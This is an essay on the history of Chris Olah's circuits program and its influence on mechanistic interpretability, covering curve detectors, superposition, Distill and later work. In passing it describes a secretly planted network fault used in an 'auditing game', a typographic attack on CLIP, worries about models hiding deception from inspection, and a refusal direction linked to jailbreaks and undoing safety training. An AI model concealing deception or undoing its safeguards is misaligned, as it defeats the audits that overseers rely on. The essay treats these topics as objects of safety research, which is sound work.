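# The conviction behind the circuits program and its influence on mechanistic interpretability

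## What the circuits program set out to show

The circuits program is a line of research that breaks trained neural networks into parts to find out how they compute their answers. Chris Olah, a machine learning researcher, led it at the AI companies OpenAI and then Anthropic. It began with image classifiers and later moved to language models. It is part of a wider field, mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations that produce a trained network's outputs. The program rested on a bet that people can fully reverse engineer a neural network into parts a person can understand. Researchers still disagree about whether the field exists because of that bet, would have formed without it, or adopted the wrong goal because of it.

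### Neurons, weights and features

A neural network is one very long calculation built from small steps that all look alike. In the image networks that Olah's group studied, each unit, or neuron, takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. That output is the neuron's activation. For inputs x₁ to xₙ,

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

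where the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Neurons sit in layers. The lowest layer takes the pixels of a picture as its inputs, and each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it. A positive weight means that activity in the earlier neuron raises the later one, and a negative weight means that it lowers it. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every picture.

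Gradient descent sets a network's weights by starting from random values and adjusting them slightly, over many examples, towards values that give better outputs. The finished network therefore contains a method for telling cars from dogs that no person wrote. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared this with ordinary software, where a programmer writes source code and a compiler turns it into a binary that a machine can run. The weights of a network resemble the binary, and the activations resemble the state of the running program. The network has no source code, and the circuits program aims to recover something like it.

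A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as an edge or a floppy ear. In the simplest case, a single neuron represents a single feature and fires when the property is present. A circuit is a group of features, together with the weights between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. One neuron in InceptionV1, the image network that the program studied most closely, fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, such neurons exist because a network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons and letting the features overlap.

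### The three claims of "Zoom In"

The program's founding statement, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), appeared in March 2020 in Distill, an online journal that Olah had helped to found. It made three claims about neural networks and labelled all of them speculative. Its model was Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about living cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the other, about how cells form, was badly wrong. *Zoom In* treated a strong version of an idea as worth stating even at that risk. It offered its claims both as empirical statements about networks and as advice on how to study them, and the advice could be good even if the statements needed repair.

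The first claim is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can rigorously study and understand them. A layer of 500 neurons produces 500 activations, which one can treat as a point in a 500-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed weighted sum of the activations, and a single neuron is the special case in which only one activation has a nonzero weight.

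The best-studied example is a family of neurons that detect curves, each at its own angle. Olah and colleagues generated images to activate these neurons as strongly as possible, and the images contained curves. The photographs that activated the neurons most also contained curves at the expected angle. When they rotated such a photograph, one detector gradually stopped firing and the detector tuned to the next angle started. They traced the weights into and out of the detectors. They then set all the weights of a replacement by hand, based on their understanding of the algorithm, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. They conceded that this evidence did not rule out the neurons also responding to some rare stimulus other than curves.

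It is odd that such neurons exist. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article, points out that nothing in InceptionV1's training explicitly rewards meaningful neurons. The training rewards only correct labels for pictures. In 2020 many researchers doubted the general claim. Some had argued that image networks rely mainly on texture, and others that readable neurons matter less than unreadable ones. Olah and colleagues responded by citing the "thousands of hours" they had spent looking at individual neurons. This is real evidence, but it is hard for an outsider to check.

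The claim also has a gap, which Olah has always been open about. Three years later, he said in his talk that he had no compelling definition of a feature. He did not want to define it as something a human can understand, because a network might use concepts that people lack. He meant a basic unit of the network's own computation, but he could not say exactly what that meant. He thought research could make progress while the definition improved, as has often happened in mathematics.

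Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand. Most of the circuits the group examined had fewer than a dozen features. The group had expected a mess but reported finding orderly structure, often with symmetries. One circuit, which runs over four layers, responds to dog heads. It has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, each of which inhibits the other, and then joins them in neurons that respond to either. The network could easily have learned a cruder design that ignored the snout's position.

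**Universality** is the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. Olah and colleagues hedged this claim most, calling their evidence anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse patterns, in four well-known image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet). Earlier work had found that neurons in different networks correlate, but this doesn't show that they detect the same feature, since a detector for fur would also correlate with a detector for dog bodies. Olah and colleagues said that circuits research could continue if universality failed, but researchers could reuse less of their work. If the claim holds strongly, they can build something like a periodic table of features and use it across models, but if it is mostly false, they must pick a few important models and start again whenever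 those models change.

### How a network recognises a car

The car detector in InceptionV1 is an example of reading an algorithm off the weights. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same weights across the whole image, one patch at a time. A small grid of weights (five by five, for instance) therefore connects an earlier feature to a later one, with one weight for each position within the patch.

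A neuron in mixed4c, a layer partway up the network, fires for cars. It has strong connections from a window detector, a wheel detector and a car-body detector in the previous layer. Each connection is a grid of weights. The weights for windows are highest at the top of the patch, and those for wheels are highest at the bottom. The weights for bodywork are positive almost everywhere, but highest in the lower part. The neuron adds up these contributions, so its activation is high when a patch has windows above, wheels below and bodywork in between, and lower when the same parts appear with the wheels on top. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from 2024, Olah described the result as a crude recipe for detecting cars.

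The weights alone would not have revealed the recipe. A grid of numbers between two unlabelled neurons means nothing to a reader, who can connect it to cars only after learning that the neuron at one end responds to wheels. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah's slides for a 2020 conference talk, therefore described reverse engineering as two difficult steps: correctly understanding all the neurons, then understanding the weights that connect them.

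One objection is that explaining a car detector by a wheel detector is only as reliable as the label "wheel detector", which is itself a guess. Olah answers that researchers can examine the wheel detector in the same way, then its inputs, and so on back to the pixels, though this takes a great deal of work. Researchers can also test a circuit by changing it. Olah reported in his slides that when the group removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network began to misclassify animals that faced right. "Zoom In" emphasizes that such a test can fail, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will do.

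Recipes of this kind describe the strong connections and leave a long tail of weak ones unexplained. Even for the curve detectors, the group mentioned many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. Another problem appears in the next layer, where the network no longer has a pure car detector and spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. This was the group's main example of superposition. They reasoned that cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so a later layer can still tell them apart, and the network saves neurons. But this makes the weights harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations, and no one can consider them separately.

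### Why the aim was unusual

Interpretability was already an active field in 2020, but most of the research did not try to reverse engineer neural networks. Olah wrote in his slides that this "generally isn't what interpretability research aims to do". One popular tool was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that mattered most to a given output, such as the answer "dog". Olah objected that even a good saliency map shows where the evidence was but leaves out the algorithm that turned it into an answer. Other methods gave a simple summary of how a whole network behaves.

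An exchange from 2019 shows how strict the new aim was. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), summarized Olah's opinions after long conversations with him, and Olah called the account pretty accurate. A reader asked whether a "faithful" translation of a network into readable code had to reproduce its behaviour exactly. Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah at OpenAI, replied that exact agreement was close to impossible. He proposed as a working standard that the readable version should be able to replace the original with no loss of final accuracy, and added that the team had no interest in readable approximations. Almost all earlier interpretability work had not attempted to meet that standard.

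The circuits program also worked from the bottom up, starting with a network's small parts, without deciding in advance what they must be. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, and Distill invited volunteers to go through them one at a time. Olah (2023) argued for this approach in *Interpretability Dreams* by explaining how the more natural one can mislead. A researcher would naturally start with a question, such as whether the network represents dog heads, and train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read that property from the activations. But one layer before a network has a dog head detector, it has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe can combine those and predict dog heads very accurately, so the researcher finds a "dog head detector" in a layer that has none.

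The program's claim to novelty has limits. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that earlier authors had proposed versions of the claims about features and universality, and that older interpretability work had often treated networks as objects of natural science. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that conventional wisdom had for decades considered these networks inscrutable, and that Olah was among the first to attempt a truly systematic program to understand them. Amodei employs Olah and admits that his own experience colours his view. But *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review from outside this group, gives a similar account, in which the field is distinguished by its ambition to reverse engineer networks comprehensively and by a strong safety motive.

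### Three claims inside one bet

The bet combines three claims. The first is that networks have understandable structure inside them, the second is that people can find all or nearly all of that structure, and the third is that finding it makes AI safer. A person can accept any one of these claims and doubt the next.

"Zoom In" mostly argues that understandable structure exists in neural networks. Curve detectors and the car circuit show some of it in one network, but they are much weaker evidence that a whole network can be recovered, since a network could contain a few thousand understandable circuits and a remainder that nobody can ever read. In his 2020 slides, Olah estimated that the group understood roughly 3,000 of about 10,000 neurons quite well, and he wrote that no one yet understood any non-trivial network. He argued for recovery by analogy with the Linux kernel, the very large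 program at the core of many computers. He expected reverse engineering a serious network to be harder than working out the kernel from its binary, but he thought people were too quick to call a task impossible when it might only be extremely hard. Daniel Filan was unpersuaded when he reviewed the post on Olah's views about a year after it appeared. He observed that a system can use concepts that are easy for humans without those concepts being apparent to anyone who inspects its wiring, as is the case with human brains, and he did not expect manual inspection of neurons and weights to scale.

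The claim about safety has a weak form and a strong one. In evhub's account, Olah listed four ways interpretability might help. The most important was auditing, in which developers look inside a model before releasing it and, if it has learned something dangerous, discard it and train another. They might also design models from an understanding of how they work, or reward a model in training for its reasoning as well as its answers. The last and least likely was to use AI as a microscope, learning from what a model knows without letting it act. Several of these could benefit from a partial understanding of the model, but the strong form needs more than that. In "Interpretability Dreams" Olah described wanting to establish that a model will never lie in any situation, including untested ones. Testing cannot establish this because it covers only the cases tried. A complete list of the model's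 features might, since one could check that no feature on it takes part in deliberate lying. A gap in the list would leave room for a rare behaviour that no one had seen, so the strong form depends on recovering all the features. Olah gave the plan "a significant chance of not working".

### Belief and working commitment

A researcher can reasonably spend a decade on a project that has a significant chance of failing, because commitment to a project doesn't require believing that it will probably succeed. Even a one-in-ten chance that people can recover the whole structure of a network may justify full-time work if success would be worth a great deal and few others are trying. The work may also go better if the researcher plans each day as though full recovery were possible. The conviction that matters in the history of this field is this kind of commitment, sustained over years.

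Olah has described his own attitude in nearly these terms. In the 2024 interview he recommended deciding to "condition on this problem being possible", pushing hard on that assumption for a while, and stepping back at times to reassess the odds. He thought society benefits when people are "almost irrationally dedicated" to particular hypotheses, because most hypotheses fail and it takes morale to test one properly. Other people can learn even from a failure, since they know that somebody tried hard. His example was caloric, the fluid that scientists once took heat to be. The theory was false, but by his account people who believed it built the early engines.

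His statements about belief are more mixed. In 2019 he thought that very strong interpretability was possible, and saw this as one of his biggest differences with other people in AI safety. In the 2023 talk he called his faith that networks are full of beautiful structure "only perhaps semi-rational". In the interview he recalled that for a time he had expected the research to end by explaining why the problem was intractable. If that memory is accurate, he was working on recovery while expecting it to fail. But he said this after a new method had given the program its first real success with superposition, when past doubts had become easier to admit.

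## How the program was kept going from 2015 to 2026

The research moved from Google to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. Each company paid for it while building its own AI systems. Olah worked on it throughout, while his colleagues, the networks they studied and the places where they published all changed.

### False starts at Google Brain

Olah has no university degree. In 2012 he received a Thiel Fellowship, a $100,000 grant that lets people under 20 work on their own projects instead of studying. In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he said the recognition had helped him more than the money, because the adults in his life became supportive once an outside organization had backed him. He later spent four years at Google Brain, Google's research group for neural networks.

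By his own account, he spent most of his first three years or so of trying to understand networks pursuing ideas that failed. He tried using topology to describe how a network bends its data, but this worked only for trivial systems. He also visualized very small networks and tried dimensionality reduction, which reduces a layer's activations to a few numbers that can be plotted. He later said the reasons for these failures were often obvious in retrospect.

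DeepDream, released in 2015 with Olah as second author, was the first result that many people saw. It altered pictures to exaggerate whatever a network detected in them, and the images looked so hallucinatory that several neuroscientists wrote to ask whether it could explain the effects of drugs. Olah thought it took him about two more years to work out how to use DeepDream as a scientific tool.

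It produced a tool called feature visualization. A researcher starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it by gradient descent until a chosen neuron fires as strongly as possible. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, also from 2021, Olah explained what this adds to a collection of photographs that activate the neuron. A photograph contains many things that happen to occur together, and any of them might be the cause, whereas everything in the optimized image is there because it made the neuron fire. The images also served as names, which helped researchers keep track of thousands of neurons, because a picture of a car is much easier to remember than the label "mixed4c:447".

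### A journal for unusual work

Work of this kind earned little academic credit. According to evhub, Olah thought that machine learning rewarded conference papers that set a new record on a benchmark or, more rarely, proved a theorem, and that hiring and promotion depended on those papers. A careful study of a few neurons did neither, so he wanted an "adapter" that would turn unusual research into something a university could count.

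Carter and Olah's *Distill* (2017) announced the journal of the same name from Google Brain on 20 March 2017, with OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research as partners. OpenAI's *Distill* (2017) announced that one of the company's staff would join the steering committee and that another was helping with funding. DeepMind (2017) sponsored an annual prize, and its Shakir Mohamed joined the committee. Michael Nielsen, a research fellow at YC Research, also served on the committee. Nielsen's *Distill* emphasized that the journal had an ISSN and a CrossRef registration, as any scholarly journal does, so that its authors could get academic credit. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, criticized the launch as overhyped and noted that most of the authors worked for Google.

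A little over a year later, the editors reviewed the journal's progress in Distill (2018). They had published only 12 papers but had reached over a million readers. The papers had been cited 23 times on average, which would have put Distill in the top 2% of journals in a standard index. The editors called this comparison somewhat unfair, since a journal that publishes very few papers can more easily limit itself to those with impact. They ran peer review through the issue tracker on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where readers could follow the exchange between reviewers and authors.

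Distill's editors were all volunteers with other jobs. Few researchers could design the interactive diagrams the journal wanted, so editors helped them, spending as much as 20 to 80 hours per article. An editor then had to accept or reject an article they had helped make. The community was also so small that authors and editors often knew each other, and the journal regularly had to find an independent editor to decide.

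Olah was one of the few people skilled in both illustration and machine learning. He told 80,000 Hours that he had not been exceptional at either, but that for a while he might have been the best in the world at combining them. His blog explained difficult ideas with drawings and attracted millions of readers. The program did much of its recruiting through writing like this, which let people learn about the subject before they had met anyone who worked on it.

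### OpenAI and the circuits thread

From 2018 Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team, Clarity. The team wanted to find faults in networks reliably rather than by chance, and it measured progress with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to use only interpretability tools to work out what had changed, without looking at the network's mistakes.

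In the discussion below Hubinger's 2019 post, Olah wrote that he had asked researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all of them wanted it to help them improve their models. His team had little to offer them. It had found a cluster of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect three-dimensional curvature, and had concluded that adding neurons at that point might make a network better at recognizing shape. Other researchers added layers, tried a dozen other changes and got much better models without understanding any of them. In 2021 Olah still knew of no compelling case in which interpretability had improved a model. He was partly glad, because it meant his research had not made AI more capable.

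The circuits thread opened in Distill in March 2020 with "Zoom In". A thread was a new format for the journal, a collection of short articles on one narrow subject, published at an earlier stage than a normal paper. Anyone could join an open Slack channel to follow the discussion, suggest an article or ask for a small project. The format made room for papers about a single family of neurons, which were small and odd by the standards of machine learning. It also gave the group much control over what counted as a result, because previous authors in the thread decided which articles to include, and an uninvolved editor decided only if they disagreed.

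OpenAI also hosted Microscope, a website that showed what activates each neuron in a set of standard vision models. Olah thought being able to study the same models gave his field an advantage over biology, where no two laboratories can examine the same animal. One organization could do the expensive work once, and any researcher could then look up a neuron by its web address.

In evhub's account, Olah also wanted to draw neuroscientists and systems biologists into interpretability, since they already knew how to trace pathways in complicated organisms. He expected they could get funding, run experiments far more easily than in a living brain, and publish new findings quickly. He hoped to attract machine learning researchers who could not afford to train the largest models, because studying a trained network costs much less than training one. A later commenter on the post thought this had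 come only partly true, because small groups still had no access to the biggest models.

One of the last large results of this period came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. The team found neurons that respond to the same idea in several forms, including one that fires for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. Because written words can activate these neurons, a handwritten note with the word "iPod" could make CLIP misidentify an apple as an iPod. Olah valued this finding because a claim about neurons had led to a concrete prediction about behaviour, which gives researchers some protection against fooling themselves. He did not think the misidentification was a grave safety problem.

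### Anthropic and the end of Distill

Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and co-founded Anthropic with several colleagues. In 2021, 80,000 Hours described Anthropic as a new $100 million research company. That sum was for the whole company, which had large models to train, so it is weak evidence of the interpretability team's budget. But Anthropic named interpretability among its central aims from the beginning, along with making large models reliable and steerable.

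The move took Olah's group away from the vision models it had studied for years. The group now had to work on language models, which contain attention heads, components that move information between words and have no counterpart in InceptionV1. Olah told 80,000 Hours that he was "presently an amateur" in this area, though his team had already reverse engineered a few simple circuits and found it surprisingly easy. He also had to answer the charge that a safety company training large models would speed up the development of dangerous ones. He had a lot of sympathy for that worry, but his main reply was that other companies would build large models anyway, and that these differ enough from small ones that safety research has to study them directly.

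Soon afterwards, on 2 July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus, which they said they might extend indefinitely. They explained in Distill (2021) that several volunteers had burned out, but did not name them. Olah drafted the notice with Nick Cammarata, who had also co-written "Zoom In", and with Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam. The editors considered handing the journal to other people but preferred to preserve it as it was. Articles already under review could proceed, and new articles could still appear in existing threads.

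Exhaustion was one reason, but the editors also no longer believed the theory on which they had founded the journal. They now thought that open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones ignored it even when it appeared in a journal with an ISSN. They also thought authors mainly lacked the time and the rare mix of skills that such articles demand, rather than a venue. The journal's structure was also doing some harm. The editors wrote a good share of the articles, which critics cited as a kind of corruption, and to avoid that appearance Distill had turned down several editors' articles that it considered valuable. The editors now recommended that authors self-publish most work of this kind.

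From the end of 2021, the Anthropic group published its work on its own website, the Transformer Circuits thread, named after the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The site kept the long illustrated articles of the earlier thread, but it was not part of a journal, so no editor outside the group could refuse an article. This made publication faster, but readers had to judge the claims for themselves or wait for other groups to test them.

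An early finding concerned induction heads, which Olah described in his 2023 talk. An induction head finds an earlier instance of the current pattern in the text and copies what came next. This lets a model that has read "Mrs Dursley" once complete the name when "Mrs" appears again. Olah reported that these heads form at a particular moment in training, when a visible bump appears in the curve that tracks the model's errors. Studying a few components thus explained something that people training models could see from outside. Later, the thread introduced sparse autoencoders for language models, which rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few learned features, and attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to a particular output.

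The program's standing had changed by then. TIME listed Chris Olah among the 100 most influential people in AI (*Chris Olah*, 2024), and Amodei argued publicly for the work.

### How marginal the work was

Olah has often said that few others believed in the program. He told 80,000 Hours that research resembles a market, where one can either work on what everyone already thinks is important and make it happen slightly sooner, or look for something that others undervalue. He thought others undervalued the idea that people can genuinely understand neural networks if they put in enough effort, and he called this "a big bet that I'm making, that most other people aren't making." Someone in his position has some reason to remember it this way, so the claim needs checking against other evidence.

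In a 2021 interview with Rob Wiblin, Olah called his approach "a pretty niche thing", and the number of people involved supports him. The citation for the circuits thread, which ran to nine articles, is meant to list every participant and has nine names. That counts only one project, and Olah thought that some work elsewhere probably shared the same approach. When he suggested that society might one day employ 1,000 people to audit networks, Wiblin spoke loosely of there being ten at present, and Olah did not correct him. Olah also noted that neuroscience had a research community larger by orders of magnitude and still had not worked out how the brain works.

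In the same interview, he said that a large interpretability field had grown up since he started, and he mentioned a significant community studying the language model BERT. But few of these people worked from the bottom up as his group did.

The program also had ample money and attention. Three of the richest AI companies employed its leader, Olah, in turn, and two of the leading laboratories of 2017 publicly supported Distill, a journal he had helped to found. A survey by 80,000 Hours found that he was one of the people its listeners most often followed. Very few researchers with an unpopular idea have had these advantages, which help explain how the work survived its early failures. Olah acknowledged such help in 2019, when he credited "amazing collaborators and multiple very supportive environments". He also asked readers not to treat the ideas as his alone, since many came from people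 around Distill.

Some colleagues were hostile. One who had worked with Olah for years told him matter-of-factly that all interpretability research was "bullshit". Olah thought few people would put it so bluntly but quite a few might believe it, and he opened his 2023 talk by offering to discuss such doubts in person. The remark also influenced the research. He told 80,000 Hours that he studied tiny circuits partly to produce something objectively correct, and small enough to check with basic mathematics, that could persuade sceptics that networks can be understood at all.

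The reception among AI safety researchers was warmer. Moderators promoted evhub's 2019 post to the top of the site's front page. The following March, Hubinger recommended "Zoom In" on the Alignment Forum as a foundation for a real field. *Transparency and AGI safety*, a review by a forum contributor, organized its account of recent progress around the Clarity team's circuits program. But the enthusiasm had limits. The post about "Zoom In" received 85 points from readers, less than half as many as a survey of safety proposals published two months later.

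Readers of the post also raised objections that have persisted. One asked about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A cell's next state is easy to predict, but there is no obvious way to predict its state after a million steps without running the whole simulation. Similarly, someone might understand every part of a network perfectly and still not understand its behaviour. Another reader replied that networks should reflect the repeated structure in the world they learn from, such as trees and cars, whereas a random starting grid has no such source of order.

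A different reader worried that researchers would learn to tell good stories about 95% of a network's weights but miss something important, such as deception, in the other 5%. One answer was that a dangerous process would probably stay hidden only if the model were actively concealing it, and that researchers could use their partial understanding in training to keep the model from ever becoming deceptive. Another was to rebuild the understood part as a separate program and measure how much worse it performed, since a large drop would mean the method had not explained much. A sceptic who had not yet read the article thought the success of very deep residual networks was already evidence against it, because these networks seem to adjust their data a little at a time instead of assembling it into ever more meaningful parts.

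All these critics, except perhaps the last, accepted that the circuits were real but doubted how much progress they would lead to. In 2020 very few people worked on the program and many doubted its larger ambitions, but the researchers had wealthy employers and an attentive audience. Calling the program marginal describes their number much better than their circumstances.

### What Olah said about the odds

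Olah's dated statements suggest that he worked steadily despite doubts, rather than with high confidence. He never seems to have doubted for long that networks contain structure worth finding, but he was unsure whether the method would work on large models and whether it would uncover everything inside them.

He was probably most hopeful in 2019, when evhub reported that he expected the task to become easier in some ways as models improved. He thought that very simple models are easy to read, but that somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to form the concepts they need and use muddled ones instead. Stronger models form cleaner concepts, he thought, and he had found InceptionV1 easier to read than the older AlexNet. He expected this to continue until models reached roughly human level, after which they might use concepts that were still clean but alien to people.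 A comparison of two vision models is weak evidence for this whole pattern.

Even then Olah qualified his optimism. A reader of the post summarized his view as being that the work had made progress so far and that there was no principled reason why it should stop before full understanding. Olah called this fair, but added that the work might well stall on models that plan, use language, or are simply very large. He also recalled that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to understand even vision models, and he suspected that critics raised their standards each time the field advanced. He wrote that he was "probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism."

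In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Chris Olah came closest to putting a number on his confidence. Asked what could make the research a dead end, he said he worried most about scale. He was relatively optimistic, meaning "greater than 50%", but immediately discounted this by calling himself "probably slightly delusionally optimistic". He also wanted other safety researchers to pursue different agendas, so that nobody would have to count on his.

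His figures show why he hesitated. The largest circuit that anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, several million times as many. His best evidence that people could close this gap was symmetry. Many curve detectors are rotated copies of one another, so understanding one explains the rest. This had made the curve circuits about 50 times simpler, but that closes only a small part of the gap. He said that applying the existing method unchanged to larger models was not what he would bet on most. He hoped instead to find larger structures, comparable to tissues in a body, that would show researchers where to look closely.

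He had also planned for partial failure, which suggests he was not sure of complete success. If nobody could understand a whole model, researchers might still understand the part that handles social reasoning and check whether the model was being manipulative. If that failed too, they might catch some dangerous behaviour some of the time and give society a better idea of how common it was.

By February 2023 Olah was more guarded. He said that interpretability might be "merely very hard but not impossible", but did not say how likely that was. He thought the work's value for safety depended on whether anyone could solve superposition, and that the field would lose a great deal if nobody could. In 2021 he had listed neurons with several meanings as one worry among others, and had said that nobody knew why they occurred.

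Olah made nearly all of these statements to people he hoped to recruit or persuade, and the resulting bias is hard to correct for because it might have made him sound either more hopeful or more modest than he was. Wiblin also pointed out that anyone who leads a research program for years will tend to be among those who expect it to work. But Olah kept working on the same question whatever odds he gave, through the early failures, two changes of employer and the closure of his journal. In 2024, after sparse autoencoders had begun to extract features from language models, he used the term "dark matter" for the features that these tools had not found and perhaps never would.

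## The case that sustained conviction made the field

On this view, mechanistic interpretability exists because a few people kept working on it through years when it brought them little credit and few results. Supporters have to show that the persistence of Olah's group, and not just its early start, changed what other researchers went on to do. They also need a reason to think that such persistence, which can look like stubbornness from outside, is good for a science.

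### Amodei's account

Amodei tells the best-known version of this history in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He dates the early work on vision models to 2014–2020. In 2021, after the move to Anthropic, he and his colleagues developed the basic mathematics and software for studying language models, and the first results came quickly. Progress then stalled because of superposition, until Anthropic and others, working in parallel, found that sparse autoencoders could separate some of the overlapping features. By 2025, several major AI companies had interpretability teams, as did a few specialized companies and nonprofits.

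A group that went only by its latest results might have given up when progress stalled. Amodei writes that theory gave his colleagues grounds for "conviction that superposition was the right hypothesis to pursue", and they kept going.

He credits Olah with proposing and seriously pursuing a comprehensive effort to understand everything a neural network does. But he says in a note that a vague idea of understanding the computations inside these networks has probably existed since people invented them over 70 years ago, and that people have tried to explain particular network decisions for nearly as long.

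Amodei admits that his experience, which was at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, has coloured his view. Olah worked at the same three companies, so Amodei saw this program more closely than he saw other groups' work, and he may well overrate it. Olah also commented on drafts of the essay, in which Amodei advertises jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team and says that the company hopes to gain a commercial advantage from the research. The essay is good evidence of how the founders understood their own work, but weaker evidence of their effect on everyone else, which has to be judged by what people outside the company chose to study.

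### Where the field's problems came from

If the circuits program set the field's agenda, its problems should appear in a list of open problems drawn up mostly by people outside Anthropic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is such a list. Its 29 authors come from 19 organizations, including universities, AI companies and nonprofits. Only three list Anthropic as their employer, and one of those did the work before joining.

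The review cites earlier work on nearly all of the problems, but it does not try to settle who posed each one first. With these citations and the program's own publications, we can trace roughly where the problems came from. The table groups the main ones under fifteen headings.

| Open problem | First posed by the circuits program? | What came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Finding better units than neurons, which often have several meanings | No | Theory from 1981, and reports of such neurons in image networks from 2015 and 2016 |
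| Separating features that overlap in superposition | In part: the program used superposition to explain unreadable neurons | The basic idea, described in 2016 |
| Fixing the faults of sparse autoencoders and similar methods | In part | Parallel work by other groups on the same technique |
| Defining a feature | Mostly | Looser uses of the word in computer vision |
| Describing what activates a component | No | Images synthesized to activate a unit, from 2009 |
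| Testing explanations | In part: the hand-set replacement for curve detectors | Most causal experiments and benchmarks |
| Making probes reliable | No | Probes in language research, from 2015 |
| Finding the circuit behind a chosen task | In part: the idea of a circuit | The standard procedure and its automation |
| Auditing models for dangerous reasoning | In part: Olah's main proposed use in 2019 | Flagging actions that a model takes for abnormal reasons |
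| Steering models and removing knowledge | No | Machine unlearning, from 2015, and later steering methods |
| Ruling out dangerous mechanisms by listing all components | Yes | Related hopes for formal proofs of safety |
| Linking small mechanisms to changes during training | Mostly: the work on induction heads | Studies of how abilities appear in stages |
| Testing universality | In part | A comparison of networks from 2015 |
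| Learning new science from a model's internals | Mostly: the "microscope" in Olah's 2019 list | Most of the applications, such as new chess concepts |
| Using interpretability in law and policy | No | Work on regulation, copyright and explanation rights |

By this count, the program posed four of the problems wholly or mostly, helped pose six, and did not originate the other five. Some of the entries are debatable, since a citation shows that a work is relevant but not that it came first. Still, it is fairly clearly an overstatement to say that Olah's group invented the field's problems.

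The case looks better in light of how the problems fit together. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between reverse engineering, which works up from a network's components, and concept-based interpretability, which starts with a concept such as deception and looks for the corresponding components. Their review gives about twelve pages to reverse engineering and two to the concept-based approach. The longer part follows a cycle of splitting up the network, describing the pieces and checking the descriptions. Olah's group studied curve detectors in recognizably the same way.

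Many of the smaller problems arise only for someone who has accepted this approach. Sharkey and colleagues discuss, for example, whether a sparse autoencoder wrongly splits one feature into several, or lets one feature absorb part of another. They also ask whether features should be treated as an unordered collection when their geometric arrangement seems to carry meaning. Nobody would spend months on these questions without believing that a network has features and that finding them is worth the effort. According to the review, there is broad agreement that finding the correct way to divide a network into basic units remains a central problem.

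Superposition shows that identifying a problem is different from getting others to work on it. By Amodei's account, Arora and colleagues described the basic idea in 2016, and it has mathematical roots in compressed sensing, a much older technique for recovering a signal from few measurements. Around 2021, the Anthropic group found that the problem was far worse in language models and decided that it had to be solved. The idea had been available for years, but it took a group that wanted to understand the whole network to treat it as urgent, because a researcher who needs only a probe for one property can usually ignore superposition.

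This evidence is partly circular, because Sharkey and colleagues limit their review to mechanistic interpretability and set aside models that are interpretable by design and methods for explaining single decisions. A list of problems for interpretability as a whole would show much less of the program's influence. Supporters can answer that the existence of a separate field, with its own name and its own list, is part of what they want to explain. That is fair, but the review then supports a claim only about mechanistic interpretability, and gives little evidence on whether the program changed how other researchers try to explain AI systems.

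### People, tools and workshops

Neel Nanda's career is the clearest example of influence. He runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main competitors. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that when he entered the field, he had always heard neural networks were inscrutable, which he found depressing but plausible. Then he came across Olah's work on image models, which had found curve detectors and a neuron that responded to all kinds of pictures related to Donald Trump. It persuaded him that people might fully understand these systems, or at least get very far. He later worked under Olah at Anthropic.

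Nanda adopted the attitude as well as the methods. He thought the ambitious plan had a good chance of failing, but enough chance of getting really far to be worth trying. Olah described his own commitment in similar terms, which suggests that a newcomer could pick up the conviction from the published work before meeting anyone who held it.

His best-known early result came from the same approach. He studied a small model that had learned modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. He examined its weights and found that it used Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities, in effect adding numbers by combining rotations. He had no idea beforehand that the model worked this way. Sharkey and colleagues use the result to argue that reverse engineering is necessary, since a researcher who looked only for the way a person would add, with simple carries, would have missed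 the model's method.

Nanda has since trained others, many of them through MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. One of his MATS scholars, Andy Arditi, led a study that found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. The review by Sharkey and colleagues cites this study in its discussions of jailbreaks, of attacks that test a model's safeguards, and of how easily someone can undo safety training. Olah's influence can thus be traced through Nanda and Arditi to problems that other laboratories now study.

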